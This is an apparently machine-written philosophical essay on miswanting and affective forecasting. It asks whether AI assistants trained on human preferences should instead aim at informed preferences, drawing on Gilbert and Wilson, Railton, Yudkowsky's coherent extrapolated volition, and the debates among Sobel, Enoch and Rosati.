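# Miswanting and informed preferences as a target for AI alignment

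## What miswanting is and why it matters for alignment

Miswanting is wanting something because one mispredicts how much one will like it. The psychologists Gilbert and Wilson named the error and described its main causes in *Miswanting* (2000). Miswanting matters for AI alignment because developers shape AI assistants largely with evidence of what people want, such as the answers they prefer and the options they choose. If people often want things that later disappoint them, a system that gives them what they want will sometimes serve them badly.

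Many philosophers and AI researchers answer that a system should instead serve informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts, including what it would be like to live with each option. Miswanting seems to support this answer because people who miswant lack such information. But the missing information is about how things feel, so one may ask why a system that has it should consult preferences at all, rather than simply aim at lives that feel good. People can therefore use miswanting to argue for or against informed preferences, and can easily shift from one argument to the other without noticing.

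### Wanting as a forecast

For Gilbert and Wilson, liking is about how a thing makes a person feel, and wanting is "a prediction of liking". Someone who wants a doughnut expects that eating it will make them feel better than they do now. This is an affective forecast, the psychologists' term for a person's prediction of how a future event or choice will make them feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out in *Affective Forecasting* that people rely on these forecasts when they decide whom to marry and which career to pursue, so the errors affect major decisions as well as small ones.

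A want can go wrong because someone imagines the wrong event. A man who hears "party" may picture a stiff cocktail reception with a harpist and want to stay home, then enjoy himself when his wife drags him along to cheap beer and hula hoops. Sometimes people know what the event will be like but are wrong about themselves. Gilbert and Wilson cite an experiment by Read and Loewenstein in which subjects chose in advance the snacks they would eat on three consecutive Mondays. Subjects tended to choose their second-favourite snack for one of the days, for variety, and were disappointed when they got it, because a week between snacks already gave them enough variety. People can also misread a feeling they have now. Someone who has just heard good news about an uncle's health may mistake that happiness for excitement about the circus, buy tickets, and be bored at the show.

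Thinking harder does not reliably prevent miswanting. Wilson and colleagues let students choose between an Impressionist print and a humorous cat poster, and asked some of them to think first about their reasons. When the experimenters phoned later, those students were less satisfied with their choice than the others. Thinking ahead can help, though. In a grocery store, a written list kept hungry shoppers from buying more unwanted items than shoppers who had just eaten. This matters for informed preferences because a person can reflect a great deal and still lack information.

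People want a promotion or a marriage because they expect the good feeling to last, but Gilbert and Wilson argue that they overestimate how long it will. One reason is that people picture the event and forget everything else that will happen in the following year. Another is that they do not foresee how readily they will come to terms with a bad outcome. In earlier work, Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be a few years after winning or losing tenure. The professors expected a great difference, but former colleagues who had been through the decision were about equally happy either way. This tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings is usually called the impact bias, and psychologists dispute its size.

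Miswanting does not make all desires worthless, and Gilbert and Wilson do not claim that it does. They say people are generally good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how intense the feeling will be and how long it will last. Miswanting therefore probably does the most harm in choices between two decent options, where the better choice depends on how strong and lasting the feelings will be.

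### Decision utility, experienced utility and Mira's two jobs

Economists use two terms to distinguish wanting from liking. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, define decision utility as the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility as how good or bad the outcome feels as the person lives it. Their example is a man with amnesia so severe that he cannot remember yesterday's breakfast. He owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Because he cannot remember the shocks, he is indifferent between the toasters each morning. They therefore have equal decision utility, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

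Modern economists had largely dropped experienced utility because they believed that feelings can't be measured and that choices reveal all one needs to know, since rational people who want to feel good will choose what makes them feel good. The second reason holds only if people accurately predict how their choices will make them feel. Kahneman and colleagues reply that moment-by-moment reports do measure experience, and that people's choices sometimes fail to maximize experienced utility. They caution that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has already made experience a relevant standard.

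In a hypothetical case, Mira must choose between job A and job B. She forecasts her average happiness in each on a scale from 0 to 10. The lived figure for each job is the average she would actually report if she took that job.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's forecast | 8 | 6 |
| Lived happiness | 6 | 7 |

Her actual preference, based on her current beliefs, is for A, but she would be one point happier in B. She prefers the wrong job because her two errors differ. If she had overrated both jobs by two points, she would have been disappointed in either, but she would still have picked the happier one.

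The table does not determine Mira's informed preference. If she wanted A only because she expected to be happier there, she will switch to B once she sees the bottom row. But she might see the 6 and the 7 and still want A, because the work seems more worth doing to her. Then her actual and informed preferences are both for A, even though she would be happier with B. It would also be odd to say that she miswants A, since she still wants it after her forecast is corrected.

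### What assistants learn from and what they could aim at

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. An alignment target is what developers intend a system to bring about or serve, as distinct from the method they use to train it. In value learning, which is one family of methods, the system infers a target from human choices, ratings, reports or other data. It typically does this by building a reward function, which *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as capturing human preferences or goals.

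The best-known method for assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The probability that a rater is recorded as preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score well.

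Behind this procedure lies an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe its most common form, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. Suppose a hundred people share Mira's forecasts and β is 1. Because they expect A to be two points better than B, about 88 of them will choose A. A system that fits the formula to their choices will infer that A is worth two points more than B, even though lived happiness is one point higher with B. More data of the same kind would only make the system more confident in that estimate. The formula allows for random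 slips, which cancel out over many choices, but a misforecast that everyone shares does not cancel out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that random noise cannot represent systematic departures from good choice.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference training works well when raters can judge an answer on the spot, such as one about South Africa. They argue that it works badly when people bring assistants their relationships and hard decisions, where the welcome answer often differs from the useful one. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also object to the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable proxy for what benefits them over time.

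Their complaint covers more than miswanting, however, which occurs when people wrongly predict how much they will like something. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who prefers flattery to truth, but that user may enjoy the flattery exactly as much as expected. Anderson and colleagues mention smokers who enjoy smoking and despise the habit, and these smokers may correctly predict how a cigarette will feel. Evidence that assistants please people without helping them therefore does not by itself show miswanting.

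If choices are an unsafe guide, alignment needs a different target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical question of how to build a target into a system from the normative question of which target to choose, and lists six candidates.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literal obedience, as when King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
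| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People form irrational and misinformed intentions |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities learn to want less |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Someone has to filter the observed preferences, and informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
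| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | One person's interest does not settle what they are entitled to, or how to weigh it against other people's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Which values, and who gets to pick them |

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of principles that combine elements of the others. Lived experience has no row of its own because it is one theory of what well-being consists in, and Gabriel notes that most accounts also count goods such as health, education, autonomy and relationships. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose another candidate, role standards, which are publicly agreed norms for how a system in a given role, such as an assistant, should behave.

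Suppose Mira asks an assistant to draft her acceptance of job A. If the assistant follows her instructions, her intentions or her revealed preferences, it writes the letter. If it aims at her happiness, it has a reason to steer her to B. If it aims at her informed preference, it first has to work out what she would want if she saw the 6 and the 7. A role standard might require it to tell her what people in jobs like A report about their lives, and then to write whatever letter she asks for.

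### The argument against informed preferences

The worry that miswanting counts against informed preferences, and not only against actual ones, can take this form:

1. People misforecast how outcomes will feel.
2. Their wants rest on those forecasts.
3. So their wants are poor evidence of what is good for them.
4. Correcting their wants takes facts about what the outcomes are like to experience.
5. So experience, not preference, may be doing the work.

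Step 1 is a question for psychology, and the errors that matter are those that change how a person ranks the options, as Mira's do. Step 2 holds for many wants but not all. Gilbert and Wilson say only that when people talk about wanting, they tend to be talking about what they believe will affect their happiness. For example, a parent may want a child to prosper long after the parent's death, and that want isn't based on a forecast of the parent's feelings.

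Step 3 depends on an unlisted premise that how a life feels is at least part of what makes it good. Kahneman and colleagues were careful to keep this value judgment separate from their measurements. With the premise added, a defender of informed preferences can accept everything up to step 3, and should welcome it as a reason to prefer informed wants to actual ones.

The disagreement is over the move from step 4 to step 5. On one view, facts about experience are evidence that Mira weighs along with everything else she cares about, and her verdict then determines the target. On the other view, those facts are the standard, so B is better because 7 is higher than 6, whatever her verdict. If she switches to B on seeing the figures, both views recommend B. They diverge only if she still wants A, so whether to accept step 5 depends on what one says about that case.

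*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives some support to step 5. It argues that theorists who "launder" preferences, by removing the effects of bias, have to decide which preferences count as distorted. They can't decide this from the preferences alone, so they draw on outside judgments about human flourishing and authenticity. This seems right, but the outside judgment need not be that happiness is what counts. One can correct Mira's forecasts simply because they are false. Yet nobody would bother to correct any false beliefs she has about the office carpet. The natural explanation is that the truth about the carpet would not change what she wants, and that explanation appeals to preference again.

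### Three meanings of "undermine"

The claim that miswanting undermines informed preferences could mean that informed preferences do not constitute a person's good, that nobody can know what they are, or that a system should not act on them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a related distinction between the normative problem of deciding on a target and the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. Within the normative problem, what is good for Mira is a separate question from what an assistant may do about it.

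Miswanting alone does little to show that Mira's informed preferences don't constitute her good. Full-information accounts hold that a person's informed preferences fix their good, so they already discount her forecast of 8 as a mistake. Refuting them would take a case where Mira has all the facts, makes no error and still wants what is worse for her, but miswanting by definition involves an error.

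The threat to knowledge is more direct. Mira's choice of A, her rating of the assistant's advice and her statement of what she wants can all come from the same bad forecast, so a system that learns from them may learn little except the forecast. Gabriel adds that many different reward functions fit any observed behaviour equally well. Reports from people already in such jobs would help show how the jobs feel, but the system would still have to work out what Mira would want given those reports. Her wants may also change once she starts work, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls the dynamic problem.

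Even a system that knew a user's informed preference might do wrong to act on it against the user's stated wish. Writing about people in general, Kahneman and colleagues argue that evidence of systematic error weakens one familiar objection to paternalism, that people usually know what is good for them. The evidence does not remove two other objections, that freedom is valuable and that those with coercive power may abuse it. Anderson and colleagues want assistants that challenge users for the sake of their long-term well-being, but only in a mode that users opt into, and the assistant should explain its pushback and leave the final decision to the user.

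A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone might think that Mira's good consists in exactly what she would want if informed, but doubt that any system could find that out, and so conclude that the assistant should write her letter to job A. Someone else might deny that her good consists in her informed preferences, but still want the assistant to follow them as the best available evidence of what will be good for her.

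## The case for aiming at informed preferences

Defenders of informed preferences can treat miswanting as evidence for their view, because full information removes this error. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would not benefit her. People can also fail to want what would benefit them, as when someone who would love pineapple has no wish to try it. A system would fail both people if it served their actual preferences, but not if it served their informed ones.

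Aiming at happiness would also handle these two cases, but it does worse in others. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a web page explaining a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of helping someone choose a pizza. Handing a vegetarian the pepperoni slice would not be much help, even if pepperoni would taste best to them. The vegetarian may know this but also care about something other than taste. A system that aims at informed preferences can correct what people get wrong without overriding what they care about.

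### From competent judges to ideal advisors

Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. Jeremy Bentham had equated a person's good with pleasure, and Mill proposed asking competent judges, people who know both options first-hand. In Sobel's version of the test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option is better for them, whatever else is true of either. Mill used the test mainly to rank pleasures by quality, but a judge could also prefer the less pleasant option.

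The test requires someone who has tried both options, but Mira has worked in neither job. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered using foresight instead of experience. In the passage Sobel quotes, the desirable is what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of attaining it. Miswanting is a failure in the emotional half of that forecast, which psychologists began to measure about a century later.

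John Rawls (1971) applied the idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good is the plan they would choose if they had all the relevant facts and had reviewed what carrying out each plan would be like. Looking at whole plans matters because one choice can affect others. Mira might be happier in job B if only the jobs are compared, but still do better with job A if B would keep her from starting a family.

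Richard Brandt (1979) asked how information could change desires. People often know facts, such as the risks of smoking, that don't change what they want. In what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, at moments when they can influence the desire. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this process, so nobody has to judge whether the desire is worthy.

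John Harsanyi (1982) required careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind in addition to the facts, so what a well-informed but furious person wants does not determine what is good for them. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) notes that Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. That exclusion is a moral one, and information would not necessarily remove these preferences, since a sadist may know exactly what cruelty is like.

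Asking what an informed person would want gives the wrong answer when the actual person needs information. In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to a film. Looking up the showing times would be good for this person, but their fully informed counterpart already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. If a person's good were whatever their informed version wanted for itself, looking up the times would not be good for the actual person.

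Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by changing the question. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, along with flawless reasoning about means and ends, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, given A's actual circumstances. A+ doesn't need to look up showing times but can still want A to do so. Philosophers call such a figure an ideal advisor.

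In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids but, all things considered, would still want him to drink them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Railton's explanation for the difference is that Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's did.

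According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because his advisor, Lonnie-Plus, wants them for him. Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie because of those same facts. Railton compares a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and therefore gives a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth. The physicist's judgment reflects the physics and does not create it, and the advisor's wishes likewise reflect what is good for Lonnie. Railton expects what such an advisor wants for a person to correlate well with that person's physical and psychological well-being, which people care about a great deal even on reflection, but he does not claim that the two always coincide.

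### Fred's diamond

Yudkowsky (2004) came to a similar idea by asking what an extremely powerful AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. He gives several reasons why handing over box A would not really help Fred. Fred wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond, and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. He would also have been happier on opening box B, and he will later wish he had chosen it.

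In the diamond example, all these reasons favour the same box. In Mira's case, the option that would make her happiest can differ from the one she would choose if she were informed, and Yudkowsky's proposal then follows the informed choice.

The full proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, covers everybody. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together, and it would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips by an AI, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but it should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings, because their tastes would still differ.

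Knowing more is the condition that addresses miswanting, while the other conditions can also change desires that don't depend on a wrong prediction. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who does not hate. Fred may have predicted quite accurately how the murder would feel, but extrapolating his wish to be a better person removes the desire to kill. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The distance is shorter in the diamond example than in the murder example, because Fred would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes.

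Correcting a person's forecast can be as short a step as correcting Fred's belief about the diamond, if the person accepts the evidence for the correction. That counts in its favour, because Yudkowsky warns people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He does not think the same limit should apply to a powerful AI. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish is deadly and then grants it on Fred's orders has not helped Fred.

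### Replacing beliefs and keeping values

In a comment under the post by crazy88, Yudkowsky illustrates the computation he has in mind with a person who is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A system that accurately models the person's decisions will predict that they drink it. So the system separates the person's values from their beliefs in the model, replaces the beliefs with its own better ones, and reruns the decision.

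In the notation of expected utility, the person picks the option c with the highest value of

Σ P(o | c) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | c) is how likely the person thinks each outcome is if they choose c, and U(o) is how much they value it. The system keeps U but replaces P with its own beliefs. Suppose the person values a drink of water at 1, a drink of bleach at −100 and no drink at 0. If they are sure the glass holds water, drinking it scores 1. If the system is sure the glass holds bleach, drinking it scores −100 under the same values, so the extrapolated person would leave the glass alone but still want water from the tap.

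The same procedure gives different results for Mira depending on what she values. In the first row below, she cares only about happiness. In the second, she also thinks the work in job A is more worth doing, and this difference matters to her as much as two points of happiness.

| | Score with her own forecasts | Score with the lived figures | Informed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness only | A 8, B 6 | A 6, B 7 | B |
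| Happiness and worthwhile work | A 10, B 6 | A 8, B 7 | A |

In the second row, correcting the forecast only shrinks A's lead from four points to one. Mira would choose A today in both rows, so the system cannot determine from her choice alone which correction is right.

Miswanting also makes values harder to separate from beliefs than in the bleach example, where the drinker is wrong about what is in the glass. Mira may know every fact about job A, from the hours to the colleagues, and be wrong only about how she will react to them. If the system treats "having job A" as an outcome and records the high value she places on it, it will mistake her forecasting error for part of her values, and better beliefs about the job won't remove it. The system has to treat her expected feelings as beliefs before it can correct them. Yudkowsky accepts that an accurate model of human decisions would be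 very messy, and that extracting coherent values from it would not be simple.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell leaves more of the weighing to the person. The comparison *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* recounts his suggestion in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. He uses "preference" to cover anything a person might care about, however far in the future.

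A film shows viewers what will happen to them, but they still have to guess how it will feel. Mira could watch herself at her desk in job A and still overrate the life, unless the film somehow conveyed that she would be at 6 rather than 8. It would have to supply Sidgwick's emotional forecast as well as the intellectual one. In slides on learning human preferences, Russell (2019) lists two related difficulties. People have what Kahneman calls "two selves", one that lives through an experience and one that remembers it, and their preferences adapt. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last third of the book, raises the further worry that nobody could take in all the lives open to them.

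### Finding out what is good without defining it

Yudkowsky's proposal can work without a philosophical theory of the good. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, a philosophical definition of what is good for a person has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, so one convincing counterexample can refute it. Someone designing an AI to find out what is good for people needs only a procedure that is accurate enough for that purpose. Similarly, a bathroom scale that is slightly off is still useful to a person watching their weight, although nobody would define weight as its reading.

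Yudkowsky asks for even less at the beginning. He proposes what he calls an initial dynamic, a first procedure for working out what procedure people would rather have. It must work well enough to answer that question, but the programmers don't have to get it exactly right, because people's extrapolated wishes can replace it. He also wants a much higher standard for acting on a remote wish than for holding back because of one. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody can now understand, that may be no reason to fill people's lives with it, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

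Even with this lower standard, Arbital considers the proposal far too difficult for the first advanced AI and recommends starting with a more limited system that carries out specific tasks.

On this practical reading, a developer can aim at informed preferences because well-informed people are usually good judges of what benefits them. Fumagalli distinguishes this use of preferences as evidence from the theory he defends, on which satisfying them is what makes a person better off. But a developer who uses preferences as evidence needs a separate idea of what benefits people, since otherwise nobody could tell when the procedure had gone wrong. Arbital's answer is to treat extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means as well as a proposal for AI, which brings back the need for a philosophical defence.

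### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges such theories. As Sobel describes it, the challenge is to anyone who holds that a person's desires make things good for them, but who counts only the desires the person would have if informed. Enoch draws a comparison with a watch. Charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism make sense because there is a right time whatever the watch shows. If the time simply were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to improve it. Improving desires with information likewise makes sense if they track a good that exists independently of them. But if desires create the good, Enoch argues, actual desires are the natural ones to count, and theorists who switch to informed desires are only patching their theory to avoid implausible results.

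Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. Testers who want to find out which flavour someone likes best may have the person cleanse their palate between samples, keep them equally hungry for each one and vary the order. These precautions ensure that the taster is responding to the ice cream and not to a trace of toothpaste. The testers do not need to know the right answer beforehand, and there need be no right answer apart from what the taster likes. Sobel accepts that information about an option has to track an independent fact, but he takes that fact to be what the option would be like, not how good it is. A desire formed without that knowledge is in a sense not for the real option, as when a woman longs to marry her sweetheart but the marriage she imagines is not the one she would have.

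Sobel also doubts that philosophers turned to informed desires to get convenient answers, since hardly anyone can say what a fully informed person would want. He rejects Enoch's claim that only a person's actual desires connect them to their good. Visitors to a town who ask locals which restaurants are good do not feel that the desires they form after hearing the answer belong to someone else.

This reply suits miswanting well, because someone who miswants has a false picture of what an option will be like. It gives less support to the view that preference, not experience, is the standard. A referee suggested to Sobel that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so the tasting only identifies the means to it. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this point, because Enoch objects just as much to theories that privilege a person's underlying aims. That is a fair answer to Enoch, but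 someone who thinks that lived experience is the standard can still use the referee's point. Enjoyment is nearly all that anyone wants from ice cream, so what an informed taster wants and what the taster enjoys will hardly ever differ, but they can differ over jobs and marriages. The tasting shows that informing a desire is sensible, but not that the informed desire is the final standard.

Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey differs from both, arguing that theories of this kind do require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most of their defenders suppose. The outcome of this dispute matters much less to a developer who treats informed preferences only as evidence. Enoch agrees that it makes sense to improve an instrument that tracks something independent, so such a developer can accept the watch analogy in full.

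### Is there an informed self to consult?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a different doubt, which also affects the evidential use. They criticize other economists for trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach treats each person as an error-free agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no grounds for believing in such an agent.

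One example is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference in framing looks like a poor reason to value the mug more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

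A case that looks more like miswanting can raise the same problem. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. The time of day when they chose is no reason to pick a different snack, but knowing that does not settle whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice.

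Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control. He knows everything the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if these facts do not settle which is better overall, SuperReasoner may also take whatever is at the front, without making any error in reasoning. In that case, Joe has no informed preference between cake and fruit.

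The objection is weaker when people are wrong about a plain fact. Infante and colleagues accept that consumers make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for the same energy, because which tariff is cheaper doesn't depend on what the consumers think. Similarly, if Mira would average 6 in job A, her forecast of 8 is wrong, and we can say so without imagining a perfectly rational Mira. The difficulty with the mug returns when she has the right figures and must weigh a point of happiness against more worthwhile work. Her choice might depend on whether a friend describes A as a sacrifice of happiness or B as a sacrifice of meaning. Asking her how satisfied she is might not avoid the problem, because people's judgments of their own happiness also depend on what has their attention.

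Fumagalli defends informed preferences by distinguishing them from ideal preferences, which are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He calls the version of the theory based on ideal preferences untenable. He defines informed preferences as requiring accurate information about the options, considered judgment and some consistency. These requirements come in degrees, and how much a person has to know can depend on the choice.

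Fumagalli's first reply to the inner-agent objection is that one can check whether a preference meets these conditions without assuming that any particular mental process produced it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also argues that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent, if they understand rationality as structural rather than procedural. Fumagalli's second reply is that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to make people better off, since ill-informed preferences can keep people from reaching their own goals and circular ones can expose them to a sure loss. This reply needs an independent measure of being better off, so it supports informed preferences more as a guide to a person's good than as a definition of it.

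For cases like the mug, Fumagalli points to a method that the economists Bernheim and Rangel developed. It ranks one option above a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the choice changes with the framing, the method doesn't rank the options unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about them. If someone values the mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in the other, the method implies that they gain by buying it for $2 and lose by buying it for $8, but it doesn't settle whether they gain or lose at $5. Bernheim concedes that the method may settle little where inconsistencies are pervasive.

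The surviving target is more modest than Railton's or Yudkowsky's. A system can correct demonstrable errors about what the options are like and then ask what the person wants given the correction. If Mira switches to B however the figures are presented, the system has good reason to treat B as her informed preference. If her answer depends on the presentation, she has no settled informed preference between the jobs, and the system needs some other reason to recommend either. Fumagalli's defence does not cover Railton's A+, who needs complete knowledge of a person and their surroundings, or extrapolation far beyond what the person could now understand. For those, it matters whether a single mind could hold so much information and still judge as that person.

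## Whether anyone could be informed enough to judge

Mira is wrong about job A because she lacks data, and reports from people in such jobs would give her most of the information she needs. Railton's ideal advisor, A+, needs to know far more: what it would be like to live each of the lives open to a person. A+ must then say which of them the person should want. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, several philosophers argued that no single mind could do both. If they are right, some choices have no answer to what a person would want if fully informed, so an AI system could not aim at that preference.

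Sobel was sympathetic to the full-information approach, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), one of the best-known attacks on it, he called it unworkable. In a later article answering Enoch's doubts about idealizing, Sobel still considers informed desires the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being, though he admits that serious criticisms remain.

### One mind and many lives

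Sobel claims that some lives have to be lived before anyone can assess them, because no description conveys what they are like. He adds that living one life can spoil a person's view of another. One of his examples, which he recalls in the later article, is the first kiss. To know which of a woman's possible first kisses she would like best, an advisor would have to experience each of them as a first kiss, but nobody can have more than one first kiss.

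Whole lives raise the same difficulty. Suppose one of them is spent in a closed religious community whose members know little of the outside world. An advisor who remembered living the other lives would enter it knowing what cities, universities and other faiths are like, and so would not find out what the life is like for someone who has never known anything else.

Sobel therefore considers an advisor with amnesia. The advisor lives one life from the inside, forgets it, lives the next with a fresh mind, and so on through all the lives. Then all the memories return and the advisor compares them. Sobel thinks this is the most plausible way to give one mind the experience it needs, but he doubts that it would work, because the advisor would look at the memories from a standpoint that belongs to none of the lives. To someone who also remembers being a scientist, a villager's contentment may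 look like ignorance. This distortion could affect even an advisor with a perfect memory, because the advisor's attitude to the life has changed.

Regaining the memories of so many lifetimes at once might also drive the advisor mad. We could assume an advisor who stays sane, but a mind that could withstand this might be so unlike Mira's that we could learn nothing about what is good for her from what it wanted.

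Sobel also points out that a person has more than one perspective to inform, which he calls the problem of too many voices. Mira will care about different things at 25 and at 60, so her fully informed self at 25 may give different advice from her fully informed self at 60. Picking one age looks arbitrary. Picking the end of her life, when she has learned most, does not help, because she could lead many different lives, each with its own last day. Combining the advice of all these selves would require a rule for weighing their perspectives against each other, and the theory doesn't supply one.

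Finally, the advisor might conclude that Mira would be better off dead. A mind used to perfect knowledge and reasoning may see an ordinary life much as a healthy person sees life after a severe brain injury. The advisor would then be judging how far Mira's life falls below its own instead of whether her life is good.

Some of these objections are weaker than others. The objections about madness and the death wish assume that the advisor has human weaknesses, and a defender can ask why an idealized judge should have them. Distorted recall is harder to remove, but how much it matters depends on how accurate the comparison has to be. People can't taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same instant, but they still know which they like better. An advisor with imperfect recall could still correctly judge that one life was much better than another, and be unsure only when two lives were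 close. A theory of a person's good might even accept that some lives can't be ranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves it undecided whether some people with thinning hair are bald.

### Whether the advisor is still the same person

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) gives another reason why choosing between ice creams is a poor model for choosing between lives. Norlin's (1995) review of the article explains the contrast. Someone who eats liquorice ice cream keeps the tastes they had before. But someone choosing between a life of close sympathy with other people and one of stubborn insensitivity to them is also deciding whether to develop certain capacities for feeling or let them wither. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would be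 so changeable that they would have no personality left with which to prefer one to the other.

This also limits the ice-cream tasting example that Sobel later used to answer Enoch. Cleansing the palate between samples works because the taster brings the same palate to each, but each of Rosati's two lives would give the taster a different palate.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her argument affects only theories that require a person to know everything about the options. A theory could instead use what the person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Rosati herself uses a standard of this kind when she describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

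Some well-known theories require less than full information. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that the person be able to imagine the options accurately. Mira could meet Williams's standard by correcting her forecast, without living through either job. Lewis's standard is harder to meet if Sobel is right that some lives can't be imagined by someone who hasn't lived them.

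Rosati has a separate objection that applies even if such an advisor is possible. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In her example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to notice how uncomfortable this makes them. To understand the woman's situation fully, her advisor has to feel what the friends feel, and so may want her to be gentler. But the woman may not care what this more empathetic version of herself wants. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want them to.

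Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that Rosati was not sure how strong this argument was. She allowed that an informed self can have authority for a person without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view. She still worried that informing someone changes them so much that it could also introduce repugnant traits.

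One way to defend the informed self is to count more of what the person cares about now. Rosati argues that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, and so deal poorly with questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivational system. If the blunt friend already wishes she were kinder, her empathetic advisor's advice reflects something she cares about. If she has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply doesn't obviously help.

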